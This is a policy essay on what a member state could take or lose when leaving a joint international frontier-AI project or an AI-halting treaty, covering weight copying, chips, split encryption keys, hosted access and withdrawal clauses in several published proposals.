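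Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a joint lab for frontier models, but its computing allotment looks small for that. The promised hours would keep about 11,400 GPUs running around the clock. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a year's allotment would come to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, and thought a run of 2 × 10^29 possible by 2030. EFAI could do about seven training runs of GPT-4's size a year, but the 2030 run would take nearly 1,400 years at that allotment. Its founders say they want to look beyond the language models behind today's chatbots, and that research may need less computing.

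A consortium of states will own EFAI, a lab due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the founders have not yet set the licenses for its models. If EFAI publishes the models, as it might given its commitment to open science, a state that left the consortium could download them like anyone else.

The same would apply to a project that the Commission selected in June. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The competition required a model with at least 400 billion parameters and offered up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to FCT's *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. Companies run this project, so no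 state could withdraw from it as France left the European fighter.

Exit would matter more in a closed project. Suppose five states train a frontier model together, each paying a fifth of the cost and hosting a fifth of the chips, and then one leaves.

### Copying the weights

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion of them by its published count. If each takes up one byte:

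size = 1.05 trillion × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes

transfer time = 8.4 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 840 seconds

A departing member could carry the model out on a portable drive or copy it over a 10-gigabit link. The copy would take 14 minutes at one byte per parameter, or 28 minutes at two.

A departing member could take a copy of the project's AI model without depriving the others of it, whereas Russia and Ukraine had to divide the ships of the Black Sea Fleet. The remaining members would lose exclusivity, since the departing member could sell or publish its copy. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a proposal for a joint project led by the United States, lists a threat to sell model weights to China among the ways other democracies might press Washington to share control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all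 economically useful work more cheaply than people.

A threat to publish the model could worry the other members more than the departure itself, because nobody can recall a published file. But the threat would often fail Schelling's test of credibility, because the departing member would give up its own advantage over every state outside the project, and probably its chance of buying chips from its former partners. The threat is most credible from a government that has little use for the model and already expects its partners to cut it off.

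The law might also favor the remaining members. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would own its models, so a departing member could hold a perfect copy with no legal right to use it. That would matter more to a company that wanted to sell services abroad than to an intelligence agency working on its own servers.

### What the copy needs

Running a model requires loading its weights into the memory of the chips that do the calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1.05-terabyte model needs at least 14 H100s, plus some memory for the text it is processing. A government could probably obtain 14 chips, but it would need many such sets to serve its ministries and hospitals at once, along with software to spread the work across the chips.

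Improving the model takes more memory. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, which comes to 16.8 terabytes, or the memory of 210 H100s, not counting the training data. Less demanding methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. A departing member with modest hardware could use these to adapt the model to its own language or laws, but to build the next frontier model it would have to repeat the whole training process on a larger scale.

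### Chips and data centers

A departing member can keep the data centers on its territory because it controls physical access to them and their power supply. In the hypothetical project, the departing member would keep a fifth of the chips, even if the project legally owned them. Using only those chips, it would need five times as long as the full project to repeat a training run. The remaining four members would need a quarter longer than the full project.

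An equal division is unlikely in practice. Forethought proposes putting half the computing capacity in the United States and the rest in other founding states. If the United States left such a project, it could continue with as much computing capacity as all its former partners combined. The departure of a country with a tenth of the chips would only slightly reduce the computing power available to its partners.

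Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches at the data centers. The other founders could then stop a departing state from using the chips on its own soil. But until they changed the controls, the departing state could also switch off their chips, so any founder could halt the whole project. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this, and mentions a milder version in which each state can destroy only its own chips. A departing state could then do less damage to its partners, but they could not stop it from using the chips it kept.

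Chips age, so a departing member would soon need new ones. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies. Each of the goods that governments control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposes an allied project that would offer access to advanced chips as a reason to join, and Forethought would let only members buy them. A member that left such a project would lose its supply of chips, as Turkey lost its F-35s.

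In a few cases, the remaining members would depend on the state that left. Forethought's founding members include the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands left, it would have only a modest share of the computing power, but its partners would struggle to expand theirs without new Dutch machines. They could keep using their existing machines for a while if they could still get parts and repairs. The Dutch threat to leave is therefore strongest when the partners plan to grow quickly.

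### Code, data and people

The training code is much smaller than the model's weights and just as easy to copy. It may be less useful outside the project, because engineers write parts of it for a particular set of chips and the network that connects them. The records of failed experiments could be more valuable. The departing member could use them to see which ideas to avoid on its next model, and each failed experiment may have taken the project weeks on thousands of chips.

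Training data is bulkier. A collection of 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes up about 80 terabytes at four bytes per token. A departing member could copy it in 18 hours over the 10-gigabit link. Scientific data can be far larger. The physics laboratory CERN, which is training a model of particle collisions with Mistral, holds about a million terabytes, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare, a new AI model*. Sending all of that over the same link would take 25 years, so a departing member would have to choose the most useful part or ask for continuing access.

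Members may also want to take back data they contributed, such as medical records or military recordings. The project can delete the files, but a model already trained on them will still reflect their influence. Engineers have no dependable way to remove that influence from a large model short of training it again without the data. Members therefore have reason to settle the terms for sensitive data before training begins.

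Staff who return home take what they have learned with them, as the British veterans of Los Alamos did. A government can recall its own officials, but it cannot order its citizens to quit a company or laboratory abroad, and the best researchers may prefer to stay where the chips are. A departing member might therefore keep the model weights but lose most of the people who understood how to improve them.

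### Hosted access

Some members might never receive the weights. The project could keep the weights in one data center and let members send requests over a network, which is how most companies use frontier models. The host could then cut off a member without touching anything on that member's territory.

In August 2026, OpenAI threatened to cut off the programming tool Cursor from its models. SpaceX had just bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. On August 28, OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of November 12. This gave Cursor 76 days, the longest notice the contract provided for, but OpenAI also said it would not supply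 Cursor with future models. A customer in that position can keep working through the notice period while its competitors move to better models.

The shutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the access on November 12 without setting a new deadline. On December 2 it announced a new agreement that also opened its GPT-6 models to the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. In return OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The notice may have helped OpenAI win these terms, but the company has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays speculation that OpenAI wanted to keep the revenue before selling shares to the public. Cursor also offered models from other companies, an alternative that a state relying on a single joint model would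 lack.

A host's government can act much faster than a company bound by a contract. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

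The interruption lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic's other models remained available. But a similar order against a joint project could lock out partner governments and their scientists at the site on the same afternoon. The McMahon Act similarly cut British scientists off from their own reports. A treaty might exempt the project from such orders. Without an exemption, a member with only hosted access would have to assume it could lose the model without notice, even if it had no plans to leave.

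A member with hosted access can still save the model's answers and use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Ten million answers of 1,000 words each would take up about 60 gigabytes, far less than the weights. The new model would learn to imitate the original on the kinds of questions the member had asked, but it could be much weaker on others. The member would also need chips to train it. The host can make distillation harder by limiting requests and watching for unusual patterns, though a government with thousands of legitimate users could spread its requests among them.

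The December agreement between OpenAI and SpaceX covers outputs as well as models, which suggests that companies take this risk seriously. Neither company has published the protections, so the agreement offers no evidence of how well they work.

### Dividing the key to the weights

The five states could agree to encrypt the weights so that no member could use them alone. Each would hold the encrypted file, which is useless without the key. They would divide the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 and that Forethought suggests for its project.

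Suppose the key is the number 7 and the states want any three members to be able to recover it. A computer picks a random curve that equals 7 at x = 0, such as:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

It gives each member one point on the curve. The five shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23, f(3) = 40, f(4) = 63 and f(5) = 92. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this type. The first three members can therefore recover the key:

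f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

Curves of this type can pass through any two of the points and still cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two members who combine their two points learn nothing about the key.

If one of the five leaves, it has one share and cannot unlock the weights. The other four have more than the three they need, so the leaver cannot block them either. Even two leavers could do neither. Three leavers acting together could take the model with them and leave the remaining two with a file they couldn't open. In general, if unlocking takes k of n shares:

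leavers needed to take the weights = k

leavers needed to block the others = n − k + 1

If the states instead required all five shares, no group of departing members could take the weights without everyone's consent. But any one member could then stop the others from using the weights by withholding its share. It could demand more hosted chips or a smaller bill each time the project needed to unlock the model. Hart and Moore warned against this kind of shared veto. Unless the members kept backups, an official's death or a lost device could also prevent the project from unlocking the model.

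After one member leaves, the others should change their shares. They can do this without revealing the key by adding a second random curve that equals zero at x = 0. If the fifth member has left and the rest add x + x², the new shares are 14, 29, 52 and 83. The key is still 7, but the former member's old share of 92 no longer lies on the curve. Combining it with the first two members' new shares would give 2 as the key.

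This protection depends on the remaining members destroying their old shares, and nobody can prove that a government has not kept a copy. Two members that kept copies could later combine them with the leaver's share and recover the key. The project could encrypt the weights again under a new key, but the leaver might still have the old encrypted file. Re-sharing is more reliable for future models, because the remaining members can create a new key for them that the leaver never held a share of.

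A larger weakness of dividing the key is that chips need the actual weights to run a model. Once three members unlock the model for use, its weights pass through the memory of machines in somebody's data center. Some chips can encrypt their memory to hide it from the people who run the machines, which helps, but the host physically holds the equipment and has unlimited time to study it. Methods that compute on data while it stays divided or encrypted are still far too slow for a model of this size.

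A member that hosts the running model therefore has a better chance of copying it than one that holds only a share of the key. Outsiders may also try to copy it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights. A joint project would have that help, but it would also admit staff from five governments, one of which might already be considering leaving.

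### How fast a copy falls behind

A copy of a model, whether stolen or taken by agreement, works as well after the exit as before, but it loses value as others get better models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

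The research group METR measures progress in another way. It estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), got 4.2 months from METR's figures for a stricter standard, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. If these trends continue, a copy of the best model would fall behind as follows:

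| Time since the copy | Points behind on Epoch's index | Growth in frontier task length, doubling every 4.2 months | Growth in frontier task length, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 7 | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 14 | 7 times | 17 times |

On the slower trend, if the copied model could handle tasks that take a person two working days, the best model a year later could handle tasks that take nearly three weeks. This projection is uncertain because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had reached that limit by the spring of 2026. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered its measurements for recent models by up to 20 percent.

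The value of a departing member's copy also depends on which models are freely available. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. If that still holds, a state that left with a frontier model would have a better model than the public for only about three months. Even if the gap has grown to nine months, the copy is a poor reward for giving up a share in the next model. The short lag should reassure the remaining members, because it limits how long the copy could do them much harm.

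The decline matters more for some uses than for others. A model that translates documents or checks tax returns will work just as well for years. In cyber defense, the departing member would face attackers with newer models, and an old copy might help little. A state that mainly wanted better public services could therefore reasonably leave earlier than one that wanted military power.

### Whether a copied model could keep up

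These estimates assume that a departing member only runs its copy of the model, but a model that could do AI research might help it build a better one. This possibility is no longer remote. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the percentages come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

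Forethought considers a scenario in which AI researchers make training 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A state with a few thousand chips could then do work that was once beyond the largest data centers. In that case, leaving with the weights just before the acceleration could be worth far more than the table suggests. Forethought's author now thinks it more likely that such an acceleration would be fairly muted.

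The remaining members would have the same model, however, and more chips to run it on. In the hypothetical project, they have four times as many as the departing member. If research depended only on ideas that the model could produce with little computing power, both sides might advance at the same speed. If speed rose with the square root of computing power, the departing member would advance half as fast and be six months behind after a year. If speed rose in direct proportion, it would be nine months behind. AI research needs large experiments as well as ideas, so some lag seems likely, and a ban on chip sales to the departing member would increase it.

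The leaver might still catch up if its former partners chose to slow down. Forethought wants a joint project partly because a monopoly could pause for months at a time to make its systems safer. Suppose the four remaining members paused for six months and the leaver kept working at half their usual speed. It would make up three months of its lag, so the others might have to shorten the pause or persuade the leaver to pause too.

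## Exit terms in proposed AI projects and treaties

Researchers' plans for states to develop advanced AI together cover votes and data centers in detail but barely mention withdrawal. Researchers who want states to halt development worry much more about withdrawal, because a state that left the agreement could restart the race.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most concrete plan for a joint project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and votes would be allocated by equity. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 percent. Later members, including companies, could buy 23 percent. The last 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not attack members or train very large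 models without the project's permission.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). A founder that opposed such a decision would need three allies to block it.

The plan's draft treaty drops the second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would have 67 percent, barely enough. Companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone. The other members would then have so little say that their right to leave would matter a good deal to them.

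The draft treaty has no article on withdrawal. It also omits two safeguards that Forethought proposed in the plan: shut-off switches for all founders and the division of the encrypted weights among them. These were meant to stop the United States from seizing control after the project had created AGI. Because the treaty leaves them out, the other founders would need to put them in another binding document. The author calls the plan a work in progress, and the omissions may not be deliberate.

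General treaty law would partly fill the gap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) quotes the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can leave only if all the parties consent, if they originally meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state can also cite an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. A founding state that wanted to leave would therefore have to argue about what the parties had intended, and half the project's chips would be in the United States during the dispute.

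The draft's rules for outsiders would probably serve as its exit terms. A former member that stayed in good standing would get a fraction of the profits, access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in AI products, but it would lose its vote and its right to buy frontier chips. If it started training its own frontier models, it would lose all AI-related trade. The remaining members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether it was in good standing. The project would keep all the models and other intellectual property. The draft has no rule for the former member's equity.

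### How Intelsat's members got alternatives

The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percent, which meant some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them on their own.

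European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they accepted these terms because they realized their technology was not advanced enough. They got a promise to renegotiate, at a time when everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent. They also created a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the temporary agreements had prohibited.

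Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, so they could learn from the consortium and build an alternative without leaving it. National systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Europe's Eutelsat followed in the 1980s. Competition from these systems and from fiber-optic cables helped push Intelsat into privatization in 2001.

Forethought's AI project would be less generous. Members would promise not to train frontier models outside it without permission, which would rule out an AI version of Eutelsat. They would still renegotiate within five years of the creation of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But this would help small members only if their position had improved by then, and Forethought acknowledges that American dominance in AI might grow over time. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against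 a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

Allies would have more leverage before they joined, because the United States needs foreign chipmakers more than it needed foreign satellite technology. They could threaten to withhold equipment or to build an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought argues that such threats might not have to be very credible, since the United States would still control most of the project's decisions. That may be true if the allies ask for little, but it is less convincing if they ask for switches that can turn off American data centers.

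### Hosted access or licensed copies

Belfield's allied public-private partnership would give members even less formal power. He expects the United States to make the decisions after informing or consulting the others. Borrowing Hirschman's terms, he writes that allies would still have voice and exit. They could negotiate before joining, raise objections later and always withdraw, so the project would have to be broadly acceptable to most of them. But he proposes no notice period, exit payment or rule on what a former member could keep.

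The value of this right to withdraw depends on the alternative. Belfield imagines a project without the United States, combining the chip industries of the Netherlands and East Asia, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers it a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defense. This alternative would probably become less attractive the longer members stayed in the joint project with the United States, since they would be paying for chips in American data centers under American guard.

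The plan would make leaving cheaper by having members decide separately on each new data center and training run, roughly every one to two years. A dissatisfied state could decline to pay for the next round and lose only what it had already spent. France and Germany similarly limited their losses when they gave up their joint fighter before its expensive second phase.

Belfield describes two ways to give members the finished model. One is hosted access, which would end the day a member left. The other is to send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could adapt the model and run it themselves. An international agency would monitor these licensees to prevent copying and dangerous modifications.

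He compares the second arrangement to a uranium enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations under inspection. The comparison works less well once a member leaves. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, and a reactor eventually uses up its fuel. A license could require the departing country to delete the weights, but inspectors could not be sure it had deleted every copy. The United States would therefore have reason to offer only hosted access to members that seemed likely to leave, and those members would have the most reason to want the weights.

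### Selling shares

In another model, open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI, and governments and citizens around the world could buy their shares. A state could leave without notice by selling its shares at the market price, whereas Britain recovered none of the £1.2 billion it had put into Galileo.

The ability to leave easily by selling its shares would give a state little bargaining power. When a state sells shares to another investor, the company keeps all its chips and the money it originally raised. The sale would hurt the company only if it lowered the share price enough to make raising new funds expensive. The state would leave without the model weights, and the company's home government could still restrict its sales abroad. A state that wanted a profit might accept this, but one that wanted secure access to the technology would gain little from the right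 to sell.

### Leaving a treaty that halts development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to keep anyone from prematurely building an AI far better than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of runs above 10^22, and require states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in monitored facilities. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council.

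Article XV would let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The state would have to give 12 months' notice and help the others certify that it could not build or run dangerous AI after it left. It would have to give up all its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. For South Korea, that would mean dismantling a major industry.

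The reason for these demands is how quickly a state that kept its chips could break the limit. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second:

10,000 chips: 10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

16 chips: 10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) = 156 million seconds, or about 5 years

A state could break the limit without building a superintelligence, since companies had already trained models above it by 2025. But a state with 10,000 chips would give the others almost no warning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that allowing any chips makes this warning time too short. They write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states destroyed their chips and chip factories. They chose to allow chips to preserve safe uses of AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough.

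A state that withdrew would still be subject to what the draft calls "protective actions". If other states had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Members would promise not to retaliate against such actions, but a former member would no longer be bound by that promise, which would make the actions far more dangerous to take against a nuclear power.

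The procedure also has a weakness during the notice year. A surprise inspection would need consensus on the executive council. With only the United States and China on it, either country could veto an inspection of its own sites while it prepared to leave.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The wording of Article XV comes from arms control treaties, and Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has similar language. Article X requires three months' notice, although Finke gives the period as six. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and reversed the decision before the notice ran out. It withdrew in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. No other state has used the article.

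Many treaty members do not recognize North Korea's withdrawal, and the United States considers the country in violation of the treaty. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but they concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's program.

The paper proposes that a state give up its equipment before it leaves, and reports finding no earlier withdrawal clause that goes so far. Such a clause would have helped with North Korea only if North Korea had complied, and a government that has decided to build a forbidden weapon has little reason to spend a year handing over the means to do so. The clause may still be useful as a warning, because if a state gave notice and then refused to give up its chips, the others would know its intentions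 while they still had time to respond.

### The case for a shorter notice period

Finke starts from a similar treaty but recommends only four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up with its members and starting to build a data center. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months. A member that had to wait a year before responding could fall behind a country that never accepted any limits.

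Finke's short notice protects a member that wants to leave for a good reason, while a year's notice protects the members that stay. Scher and colleagues would use sanctions, and if necessary force, against the outsider so that no member needed to leave. Finke assumes that members would have no technical means to stop one another and that fear of a bad reputation would be the main restraint.

He would also have the treaty last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A government that dislikes the limits might then wait for them to expire instead of withdrawing, though companies could spend the final year preparing to race. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. He points to the relative success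 of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which bound its parties for about 14 years before any of them could end it on two years' notice.

### How much changes during the notice period

Notice periods that work for aircraft may be too long for AI. If the length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, the growth during a notice period is:

growth = 2^(months of notice ÷ 4)

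| Notice | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | F-35 memoranda, NPT | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 2 times |
| 6 months | START | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | GCAP, space station, Article XV | 8 times |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | 64 times |

In a joint development project, when a departing member loses access to new models could matter more than any exit fee. A member that keeps full access through 12 months' notice may leave with a model that can handle tasks eight times as long as the model it had when it gave notice could. If the other members end its access to new models as soon as it gives notice, it will leave with the old model after paying its share for another year.

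Neither Forethought nor Belfield sets such a date. One compromise would let the departing member pay for and receive only the models whose training began before it gave notice. The other members could still delay a training run until the notice arrived, so the treaty would also have to define when a run begins.

The eightfold figure applies differently to a treaty that halts development, because members' models should improve little during the notice year if the halt works. The greater danger is better training methods, which Scher and colleagues estimate have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If secret research continued at that rate, a state that hid some of its chips could do three times as much with them by the end of the year. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips.

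### Does a costly exit keep members in?

Finke warns that states may refuse to join an agreement that gives up too much of their sovereignty, or may join and then violate it. Suppose staying outside a project is worth 40 to a state. If the state joins, it has a 60 percent chance of a project worth 60 and a 40 percent chance of one worth nothing, in which case it would want to leave and get its 40 back:

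value of joining = 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (40 − exit cost)

If exit is free, joining is worth 52 to the state. If exit costs 30, joining is worth 40, the same as staying out, and at any higher exit cost the state does better to stay out. A large charge for leaving, like the development costs Germany would have owed in 1992, could therefore lead fewer states to join.

But a state also benefits when its partners find it hard to leave, so each government would like to be able to leave easily while the others cannot. Suppose an exit cost of 40 made every member stay and so raised the chance of success to 75 percent. Joining would then be worth 45, and the state should accept even though it could no longer leave at a profit.

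This argument for making exit difficult fails if the rules do not bind the host, whose departure would do the most damage. Smaller members would be locked in, but the chance of success might stay at 60 percent, making joining worth only 36 to them. The concern is plausible because the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. In Belfield's partnership, it could keep the entire data center and stop answering its partners' requests.

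Scher and colleagues list stronger measures that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either measure would penalize a withdrawing host without a military attack, unless the host removed the controls. States could also put their most important chips in a third country, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. A departing country would find this harder to evade, but the United States and China would have to give up physical control of their best chips as soon as they joined.
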